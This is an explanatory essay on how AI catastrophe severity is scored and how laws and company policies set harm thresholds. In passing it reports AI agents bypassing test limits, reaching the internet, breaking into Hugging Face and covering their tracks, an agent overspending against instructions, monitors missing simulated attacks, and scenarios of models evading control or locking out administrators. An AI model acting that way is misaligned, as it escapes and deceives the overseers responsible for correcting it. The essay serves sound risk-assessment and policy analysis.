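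Physical limits on AI systems, such as the maximum speed of signals, are too loose to help, since a system could kill a great many people without approaching any of them. A limit on access may be tighter. If a bank refuses to let an AI agent spend more than $10,000, the agent can't lose more than that through its payments, however intelligent it is. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that greater intelligence mainly helps a system choose among the actions already open to it, while control over infrastructure gives it new ones. It adds that slow experiments hold a system back. But the paper concedes that its safeguards can't stop a system that bypasses them and immediately uses what it gains. OpenAI's agents bypassed their limits when they reached the internet from a closed test.

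Developers could also try to show that a particular model cannot do something that every route to disaster requires, but they would first have to find such a step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sketches one scenario in which a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity goes extinct. The scenario has no rate for any of its steps, unlike the ignition report, which had one for each transfer of energy. The paper observes that people who discuss sudden loss of control tend to put less effort into concrete scenarios and risk models.

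A lack of evidence for danger doesn't set an upper bound on the potential harm. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most components of loss of control only weakly plausible but describes the overall probability as indeterminate. These findings are a reason not to forecast catastrophe by default, but they are much weaker than a demonstration that some necessary step fails even under generous assumptions. A new AI model could also change the evidence within months.

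Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher whose p(doom) is at least 99 percent, argues on the other side that keeping a superintelligence safe forever is impossible. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument, it would be like building a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run for a century or more without a single bug. The laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion, but no comparable law makes every bug lead to disaster. Most bugs in aircraft software, for example, never cause a crash. Yampolskiy may be right that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but this would be true whether the yearly chance of catastrophe was 50 percent or one in a billion.

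Reactor engineers use a more practical method, estimating the chance of an accident rather than trying to prove it impossible. They combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators, many of which they know from long experience. AI developers could do the same for monitors and off switches. Anthropic's test, in which its monitor never caught 20 of 40 simulated attacks, is a start. But the testers chose those attacks, and a capable AI system trying to avoid detection would choose attacks it expected the monitor to miss.

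## Scales that count deaths, dollars and permanence

People can try to estimate how bad a disaster would be even when they can't calculate how likely it is. Researchers have built several severity scales for AI that sort outcomes by deaths, money lost or how hard the harm is to stop. Ratings of even a simple event, such as a power failure, vary across three recent scales because the scales set their boundaries in different places and imply very different monetary values for a human life.

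### Why each step multiplies the harm

Most severity scales are logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the harm instead of adding a fixed amount. Earthquake magnitude is the most familiar example. With each increase of one in magnitude, the ground moves ten times as far and the earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy, so a magnitude 7 earthquake releases about 1,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 5.

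A linear scale would be almost useless for harms that range from one death to eight billion. On a one-metre ruler representing eight billion deaths, a disaster that killed a million people would be an eighth of a millimetre from zero. Estimates of large harms also tend to be off by a factor of three or ten, and an error of a given factor covers the same distance anywhere on a logarithmic scale.

An earthquake's magnitude measures its size rather than its damage, so a magnitude 7 under an empty desert may hurt nobody. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale is closer to what AI researchers need, because it rates consequences. It has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island was a Level 5 and Chernobyl a Level 7. The scale also rates safeguard failures that harmed no one, up to Level 3, which is one way to score a near miss. One limitation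 is that it has no Level 8, so Fukushima is also a Level 7, although Chernobyl released several times as much radioactive material.

The forecaster Nate Silver borrowed the idea for his "technological Richter scale", which he described in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. It runs from 1 to 10 and measures how much a technology changes the world. Post-it notes are a low 6, credit cards a low 7, and cars and the internet are 8s. Fire and the printing press are 9s. The rating doesn't depend on whether the change is good or bad, so an AI that cured most diseases and an AI that destroyed civilisation could both be 10s. The scale also rates AI as a whole, so it doesn't measure how much damage a particular loss of control would do.

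### Twelve scenarios priced in dollars

To build a scale specifically for loss of control, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research graphed the severity and persistence of the 12 scenarios whose harm they could estimate. For about half, they found a published estimate of the harm from a similar disaster, and for the rest they made their own rough calculations.

They then converted each loss to a score between 0 and 100:

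score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A loss of $1 scores 0, a loss of $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase adds about 6.8 points. The table applies this formula to the calculated losses.

| Scenario | How they priced it | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of a price for all human lives and the world's total wealth | $543.5 trillion | 100 |
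| An AI releases a lethal virus | Deaths of 25 to 35 percent of humanity, at $50,000 a life | $120 trillion | 96 |
| People shut down an automated economy they depend on | The 15 percent fall in world output from 1929 to 1932 | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| An AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | The cost of Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| A security AI locks administrators out of critical systems | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole United States | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
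| Military AI systems draw the US and China into conflict | Forecasts of the trade lost in a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| AI systems cause blackouts in the US and Europe | 5 to 15 percent of demand unmet for three months | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | Medical costs if 1 percent more US adults had an anxiety disorder | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
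| An AI steals money to bribe and harass people | "Billions of dollars", read as $3 billion | $3 billion | 64 |

The top value is the average of two estimates. The jurist Richard Posner estimated in 2004 that extinction would cost $600 trillion, assuming that each life is worth $50,000. The other estimate, $487 trillion, is the value of everything that people own. Their average is $543.5 trillion, but the graph labels the top $555 trillion and the formula uses $550 trillion. These discrepancies change the score by less than a tenth of a point. A discrepancy in the cost of the cheapest scenario matters more. A footnote puts it at $30 billion, and the appendix puts it at $3 billion.

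Stix and colleagues divide the graph into three classes:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are easy to contain. An OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs, when the user had told it only to find the cheapest option, is an example. It would score 10.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that cause great damage and are difficult to contain, but not impossible.
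- Strict loss of control covers events that are as severe as possible and permanent, such as extinction.

The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. Stix and colleagues based it on the 2011 US government assessment, which set a cut-off of $100 million for floods and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. They chose the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation. If they had chosen the lower one, a loss like Knight Capital's $460 million trading loss would be in the middle class instead of the lowest, had an AI system caused it.

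All 12 scenarios cost more than $1.4 billion, and Stix and colleagues infer that researchers don't mean smaller events when they discuss loss of control. This is weak evidence, because people who write scenarios about AI usually choose dramatic ones. The upper boundary is even less firm, and they describe it as illustrative. Bounded loss of control covers everything between the two boundaries, and its largest loss is almost 400,000 times its smallest. It includes both a large theft and the death of a third of humanity.

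Stix and colleagues also used the same dollar estimate for both axes of the graph, because the scenarios contained too little detail to price persistence separately. Every scenario therefore falls on the diagonal, and the graph can't distinguish a system that did modest damage for decades from one that did the same total damage in an hour.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They don't estimate how likely any scenario is, and they suspect that extinction is overrepresented among the 12 because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. They also suggest that later researchers could score each affected person's health between 0 and 1, or measure lost wellbeing, instead of using economic loss.

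### Six levels with growing gaps

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors trace a path from something an AI system can do to a harm in society, then assign the harm to one of six Harm Severity Levels. Each level has a minimum number of deaths and a minimum loss in dollars.

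| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Dollars per death | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | $10 million | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million | The Second World War |
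| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | $800,000 | A third world war |

The spacing comes from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Wisakanto and colleagues start at 21 and multiply successive Fibonacci numbers together:

- 21, which they round to 20
- 21 × 34 = 714, or about 700
- 714 × 55 = 39,270, or about 40,000
- 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030, or about 3.5 million
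- 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320, or about 500 million

Each product is the top of one level and the bottom of the next. The steps therefore grow, from a factor of about 20 at the bottom to 144 at the top. Wisakanto and colleagues say this reflects how harm from AI can cascade from a local incident to a global threat. But they picked the starting point to produce practical levels, and they offer no data that favour these steps over others. Multiplying by 55 each time would also take the scale from one death to 500 million in five steps.

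The fourth column of the table divides damage by deaths. The result is $10 million per death at four of the six levels but only $1 million at Level 4. This suggests a misprint in Level 4's minimum damage, which was probably meant to be $400 billion. Level 6 could not follow the same ratio, because $10 million for each of its 500 million deaths would be $5,000 trillion, about ten times the world's wealth. The table also shows more people losing their jobs at Level 4 than at Level 5, which is presumably another mistake.

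The levels are deliberately coarse. Wisakanto and colleagues think exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise, so they also sort likelihood into bands, each ten times as wide as the last. If assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning and then favour the highest reasonable estimate. This guards against overlooking a danger, but it also tends to make the final ratings too high.

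### What 272 experts expected

Researchers can also use scales to collect opinions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts on AI risk rated 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. 214 of the experts completed all three rounds.

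The severity scale had five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. "Substantial" harm, the middle level, meant up to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in losses. "Severe" harm meant up to a million deaths or $100 million to $10 billion in losses. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. No level covered losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, because Saeri and colleagues had raised the minimum loss for "catastrophic" harm after finding that some of the risks were already costing more than $10 billion a year.

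Each expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each outcome was by 2030. Loss of control wasn't one of the 24 risks, but two of them are similar to it. If organisations took no further precautions, the experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, the highest figure that Saeri and colleagues highlight. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 12 percent. For AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers didn't intend, the same precautions lowered the estimate by eight points to 9 percent, which implies about 17 percent without them.

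The figure for dangerous capabilities overstates the risk from uncontrolled systems because it includes harm from people who use those capabilities on purpose. A loss of a little over $100 billion would be enough to count toward the 21.5 percent, so the figure is not the chance of a million deaths. Such a loss is about a tenth of a percent of the world's annual output and less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind when they gave their percentages.

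The experts may also have been too pessimistic. They study AI risks for a living, many volunteered for the panel, and they rated only the risks they knew best. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, but a catastrophe in those tournaments could mean 800 million deaths, so we can't tell from comparing the estimates which group is right.

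The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without further precautions. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation, because the risks overlap and one disaster could count under several headings.

Average scores on a scale like this can hide the worst outcomes. Dangerous capabilities and false information had similar averages, 3.49 and 3.44 out of 5, but the chance of catastrophe was 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 12.8 percent for false information. Suppose one risk is certain to do substantial harm, and another has equal chances of doing negligible or catastrophic harm. Both average 3, but the first would cost at most $100 million, while the second would cost at least $50 billion on average.

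### One power failure on three scales

Suppose an AI system managing a regional grid locks out its operators in winter. Ten million people have no electricity for a week, and 250 of them die before engineers regain control. The region normally uses 12 gigawatts, so it goes without about 2 million megawatt-hours. Stix and colleagues priced lost electricity at $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, and the lower price gives a loss of about $20 billion.

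| Scale | Rating by 250 deaths | Rating by $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | No separate rating | 70 out of 100, Bounded loss of control |
| Harm Severity Levels | Level 2 of 6, Tragic | Level 3 of 6, Severe |
| Delphi study | Level 4 of 5, Severe | In the gap between Levels 4 and 5 |

The same event can rank near the bottom of one scale and near the top of another. "Severe" is the third of six levels in Wisakanto and colleagues' scale and the fourth of five in Saeri and colleagues' scale, where it covers events causing from about 100 to a million deaths.

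Doubling the size of the region would raise the loss to $40 billion. Under the Harm Severity Levels as printed, the event would then move to Level 4, alongside the Iraq War. If the minimum for Level 4 is really $400 billion, the event would stay at its original level. Its Delphi rating would remain in the gap.

Deaths have little effect on the Apollo score. If the same power failure killed 25,000 people instead of 250, and each life were valued at $50,000, the loss would rise from $20 billion to about $21 billion and the score from 69.9 to 70.1. The power failure would also score 70 for persistence, even though engineers ended it within a week.

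### The price of a life

Governments put a dollar value on deaths when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They usually start from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use values of roughly this size. The figure measures how people trade money against small risks to themselves, not how much money anyone would accept to die.

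All three scales imply a dollar value for a life, but only Stix and colleagues state one. They took their figure of $50,000 from Posner and used it for the pandemic and for one of their two estimates of extinction. The Harm Severity Levels mostly imply $10 million per life. The Delphi study classes both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, which implies $100,000 per life. Saeri and colleagues didn't intend to set an exchange rate, and they acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equally bad.

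Raising the price of a life 200-fold, from $50,000 to $10 million, can reverse the order of the disasters. At the lower price, the lethal virus costs $120 trillion, less than a quarter as much as extinction. At the higher price, it would cost about $24,000 trillion, 44 times the figure for extinction in the same table. The price also matters at the bottom of the scale, where an AI system that killed people but damaged nothing else would have to kill 28,000 to pass $1.4 billion at the lower price, but only 140 at the higher one. Stix and colleagues would surely not describe 20,000 deaths as a Deviation, but at $50,000 a life the event would fall within their dollar range for one.

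A price per life based on small risks stops making sense when the disaster is very large. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each gives $80,000 trillion, more than 160 times what everyone in the world owns, so humanity could never pay it. That is a case for a lower price in such disasters, but it doesn't show that $50,000 is correct.

The 12 scenarios also mix several pricing methods. Stix and colleagues priced the lethal virus by the lives lost and the terrorist attack by the economic cost of Covid-19. Pricing Covid-19 by its roughly seven million officially recorded deaths, at $50,000 each, would have given $350 billion instead of $14.4 trillion. The difference between the two pandemics on the graph therefore partly reflects how each was priced.

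It would be safer to report deaths and dollars separately and let readers decide how to weigh them. Someone choosing between two precautions will still have to weigh deaths against dollars, but others will be able to see the dollar value they assigned to each death.

### Extinction as a finite number

Treating extinction as a loss of $543.5 trillion makes it about 4.5 times as bad as a pandemic that kills roughly 30 percent of humanity. An official who relied on these figures would consider a 1 percent chance of extinction as bad as about a 4.5 percent chance of the pandemic.

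Many philosophers would object to pricing extinction this way. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and civilisation might last for millions of years. Neither of the prices that Stix and colleagues averaged was meant to include such a future. One was the world's wealth, which is what people own today. The other was Posner's $600 trillion, which at $50,000 a life comes to 12 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive but far fewer than might live later.

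An infinite price on extinction would be worse for making decisions, because any action with the slightest chance of preventing extinction would be worth any cost, and two such actions would be equally valuable even if one was a thousand times more likely to work. A finite number avoids this, but it has to come from a judgement about how much future people matter, since no market price or insurance record can supply it.

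The other two scales put extinction in a wide top level instead of pricing it. Level 6 of the Harm Severity Levels starts at 500 million deaths, so it doesn't distinguish between losing one person in 16 and losing everyone. The Delphi study's top level starts at a million deaths, one eight-thousandth of the world's population. Two disasters can therefore share the highest rating and differ enormously, as Chernobyl and Fukushima do.

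### Harms without a price

Some of the outcomes that most worry AI researchers might not kill anyone or cost any money. An AI system might take over the decisions that now belong to voters and governments, and then run the economy well enough to raise world output. A scale based on economic loss would count this as a benefit, even if people could never again change how they were governed.

Stix and colleagues leave this kind of disempowerment out of their taxonomy because its effects are too uncertain to put a number on. That is a reasonable limit for a first attempt, but it affects what the graph appears to show. Two of the four extinction scenarios come from works about permanent disempowerment, which describe extinction as a likely way for it to happen. Stix and colleagues plotted the extinction because they could put a number on it.

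The email assistant scenario has the same problem on a smaller scale. In the original story, a popular program makes people more distrustful of each other over several years. Stix and colleagues assumed that an extra 2.74 million Americans would develop an anxiety disorder and multiplied by $2,305, the average yearly medical cost. The result, $6.3 billion a year, is a conservative estimate of the medical bills, but it leaves out the damage to friendships and working relationships that the story is mostly about.

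Saeri and colleagues instead describe such harms in words. Their top level includes worldwide democratic collapse and permanent authoritarian rule. The scale therefore includes lost self-government, but ranks it with a million deaths, and they concede that it might belong closer to 100 million. Experts could give the same rating while disagreeing widely about how severe that loss would be.

### Precise scores for invented events

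Stix and colleagues put a precise cost of $13.3 trillion on the security AI scenario, a story in which hospitals and ports "slow to a crawl". As a similar event, they chose Hurricane Maria, which did $90 billion of damage to Puerto Rico, or 87 percent of the island's annual output. The same share of US output would be $25.4 trillion. Scaling up Hurricane Sandy in a similar way gave $1.28 trillion, and they averaged the two figures.

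The estimate's weak step is the assumption that an AI system which blocks administrators would do as much damage as a hurricane that flattens power lines and houses. The hurricane figures are real and anyone can check the arithmetic, but the 20-fold range between the two hurricanes doesn't capture this uncertainty, because both ends depend on the same assumption. The choice of average also matters. The midpoint between the two hurricanes on a logarithmic scale is $5.7 trillion, less than half the published figure.

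Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* that numerical scores for AI harms are often arbitrary even when the events are real. They point to curators of the AI Incident Database who gave the same incident different severity ratings because they had incomplete information. Vei and colleagues therefore prefer to rank harms from least to most severe without claiming to know how far apart they are. In their tests, the rankings stayed fairly stable when they changed the amount of data or added errors to it.

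Ranking suits the 12 scenarios reasonably well. Few people would dispute that extinction is worse than a $3 billion theft, whatever dollar value they put on extinction. But a government can't use a ranking to decide whether to spend ten times or a million times as much on preventing the worse event. Ranking also doesn't avoid the dispute over the dollar value of a life, because that value determines how some disasters rank.

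Statistical ranges can also give a false impression of accuracy. Saeri and colleagues report that the 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities has a 95 percent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4 percent. This interval describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. If such experts as a group are too worried, or not worried enough, surveying more of them would narrow the interval without bringing the average closer to the truth.

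## Catastrophe thresholds in law and company policy

An AI company needs to know whether it has to act on a potential disaster, even if people disagree about whether the disaster belongs on level 3 or level 4 of a scale. Lawmakers and companies therefore use catastrophe thresholds, which are amounts of harm, usually in deaths or dollars, above which a rule applies.

The AI thresholds specify when a duty applies, not how much harm is likely. Similarly, US banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, but that figure doesn't predict the size of the next deposit, and exceeding it doesn't prove that a customer is a criminal.

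### The state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines catastrophic risk partly by the amount of harm. A frontier model would have to "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

The second part is how the harm comes about. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A harm has to satisfy both parts, but the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, *California's SB 53*, lists the amount of harm and the three routes together as four items. A reader could easily think that any model that evades control poses a catastrophic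 risk under the law.

The risk also has to be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't set a minimum probability for either. A developer that sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $2 billion loss has to judge for itself whether the risk is material.

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their models, but it doesn't ban models that pose such risks. These developers must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers of any size that train frontier models have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which can be much smaller than a catastrophe. A loss of control that injures one person qualifies. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic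 risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026).

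### Company policies and the EU code

OpenAI has two thresholds, one much higher than the other. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own safety policy, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

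The figures in the Preparedness Framework date from April 2025. The 2023 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, gave the same dollar figure but referred to "many individuals" instead of giving a number of people. The current figures may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

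Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave similar examples of a catastrophe: thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, so it may no longer use these figures.

Google DeepMind has not set a numerical threshold for severe harm. Six outside reviewers examined its argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the argument never defined severe harm. Elsewhere, DeepMind had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide which harms qualify. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.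 DeepMind is right that a company shouldn't settle this question for everyone, but nobody can check a claim that a model can't cause severe harm without a definition of severe harm.

The EU's code doesn't set a numerical threshold either. The AI Act describes systemic risk as a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale, for example through effects on public health, safety or fundamental rights. The code leaves companies to define their own risk tiers, and OpenAI bases its tiers on what models can do. A model reaches the top tier for loss of control if, among other things, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and monitoring can't reliably detect its attempts to evade control.

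| Rule or policy | People | Money | Single incident? | Link to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Yes | Material contribution, by one of three routes |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Yes | Material contribution, by one of three routes |
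| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes | Material contribution |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | Not in the definition | Not in the definition |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 version | Thousands dead, as an example | Hundreds of billions, as an example | Not in the definition | The model directly causes the harm |
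| Google DeepMind | No number | No number | Refers to "incidents" | Not in the definition |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No number | No number | No | Risk specific to the most capable models |

### Why the numbers are so far apart

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's higher threshold is at least 40 times its lower one in people and 200 times in money. The two thresholds cover many of the same models, so a disagreement about how dangerous AI is can't explain the gap.

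The most likely explanation is what happens when a risk crosses the threshold. A company that sends California an unnecessary report loses some staff time, so lawmakers can set a low threshold, and they also want the information. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and they think California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

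OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. An unnecessary delay could cost the company a great deal of revenue, which gives it a reason to set a high threshold. OpenAI's stated reason is that a high threshold gives the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size, and both reasons could be true.

Here too, the threshold seems to depend more on what happens when an event crosses it than on what the category is called. A threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars would suit a national emergency, since the worst natural disasters cost roughly that much. Yet the US government's 2011 assessment treated a $100 million flood as a national-level event. That assessment was for planning, so including one flood too many did little harm.

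OpenAI uses the harm figures to decide which abilities to worry about, then tests models for those abilities, so it can act before anyone has counted losses. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI's Astra model reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. In November 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and released it to a small group of vetted customers, presumably without expecting them to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

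Competition can also lead a company to loosen its rules for the same level of potential harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

A threshold for release also comes too late to prevent some harms. The agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, for example. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for research and internal use as well as for release, and SB 53 also covers internal use.

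### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

Two expensive computer failures, neither of them caused by an AI system, make good tests of these definitions.

In June 2017, attackers hid destructive software called NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya spread by itself through company networks around the world and made data on the infected computers unrecoverable. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

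On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. It crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

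Neither event has a confirmed death toll, so whether it meets a definition depends on the financial loss and how the harm came about. The table covers two hypothetical versions of each event, both involving an AI model, and shows whether the harm would fall within each definition. These answers are interpretations, and no court has ruled on cases like these.

| Imagined version | California and New York | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | EU rules | DeepMind reviewers' definition |
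|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes and releases NotPetya on its own | Yes | No, too small | Probably | Yes |
| Military officers use a model to write NotPetya, then release it themselves | Probably not | No, too small | Probably | Yes |
| A model with permission to publish CrowdStrike's updates publishes a faulty one | Probably not | No, too small | Possibly | Yes |
| A model publishes the same update after evading a required human approval | Possibly | No, too small | Possibly | Yes |

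The first two rows involve identical damage, but California's law would treat them differently because people supervise the cyberattack in the second, and helping to write a worm isn't one of the law's other two routes. The third row is a mistake by a model doing what its user allowed, so it isn't a crime or an escape from control, however much damage it does. A developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 without planning for an accident like CrowdStrike's.

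The fourth row is uncertain because of the word "property". SB 53 includes intangible property, so the data NotPetya destroyed should count. Most of the CrowdStrike losses came from cancelled flights, idle staff and lost sales, and a court might not consider lost business a loss of property. An earlier draft of the bill referred to damage to "rights in money or property", according to the California State Assembly's analysis, which might have made it easier to argue that lost business counts. OpenAI's "economic damage" would clearly include lost business, but NotPetya's $10 billion is a twentieth of $200 billion.

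### Single incidents and shared blame

The CrowdStrike outage was plainly a single incident, since one update caused it. NotPetya probably was too, although it hit many companies separately. But if an uncontrolled AI system stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies over a year, using a different method each time, the total would be $2 billion, and the developer could argue that the largest single incident was $2 million, or 0.2 percent of the threshold.

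An earlier draft of California's law would have answered this argument, because it covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final law lowers the threshold to more than 50, which makes it stricter about sudden disasters, but it is weaker against a long series of small thefts.

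Causation clauses matter because large failures rarely have a single cause. Three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft released a fix for one of the weaknesses that NotPetya exploited, but many victims hadn't installed it. CrowdStrike's checking software had a fault that let the bad update through. If an AI model had written that update, the model would have been one cause of the failure, along with the checking software and whoever relied on it.

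"Materially contribute" allows for shared blame. The original RAISE bill was narrower and required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A developer could have argued that customers don't usually let a model update millions of computers without a working check. Anthropic's 2023 wording was also narrow, covering only devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. A model that only made NotPetya quicker to write would not be covered if the attackers could have written it without the model, as they did in 2017.

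### Should thresholds be fixed numbers?

Fixed numbers make a company's duties more predictable. If New York and California use the same numbers, a developer can assess its models once for both states. Fixed numbers also prevent a developer from weakening its plan by quietly redefining "catastrophe". They are easier to enforce too, because a court can compare a $1.3 billion loss with a $1 billion threshold much more easily than decide whether a loss "significantly harmed humanity".

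But this certainty mostly comes after the disaster. Before a release, someone has to estimate whether a model poses a material risk of doing $1 billion in damage, and honest experts' estimates could differ by a factor of 100. The threshold is still useful because it defines the question they disagree about.

Fixed numerical thresholds also miss harm that is slow, widely spread or hard to price. Suppose a hiring model unfairly rejects three million applicants, costing each $500 in lost wages. The losses total $1.5 billion, but there is no single incident, nobody is injured, and lost wages may not count as property damage.

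Near misses are another gap in these thresholds. The Hugging Face break-in caused no known deaths and far less than $1 billion in losses. It could count as a critical safety incident in California only if the agents' attempts to cover their tracks amounted to deceiving OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. That is a matter of judgement that the law's numerical thresholds wouldn't help settle.

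*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much broader approach. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies had promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable. The paper's first draft covered only malicious uses of advanced capabilities. After workshops with outside experts, Raman and colleagues added harms such as large-scale discrimination and job losses, which build up as AI systems spread through important services. Their definition of intolerable risk includes severe harm to public safety and human rights, economic loss, and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms".

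They recommend that developers:

- leave a margin of safety, because both the tests and the safeguards may be worse than they look
- measure any increase in risk against a suitable baseline
- estimate the likelihood of each harm as well as its severity, and describe in words what they can't quantify
- set thresholds together with governments, researchers and the public.

OpenAI already leaves one kind of safety margin. It treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as over a capability threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were. The baseline for measuring added risk matters because small increases accumulate. If each of five models raises a risk by 20 percent over the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but the last model carries about 2.5 times the original risk. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI avoids this problem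 by comparing models with the tools available in 2021.

The broad definition is harder to use because people disagree about which changes in values are unwelcome, and a regulator who could block a model on that ground would have enormous discretion. Raman and colleagues leave the final red lines to the groups they want to bring together, who may not agree either. They ask for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and err on the side of safety. Such thresholds are easy to defend for a duty to report, where a mistake wastes a few days of work, but a vague threshold that could stop a release would need much stronger support.

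## How comparisons change what people believe

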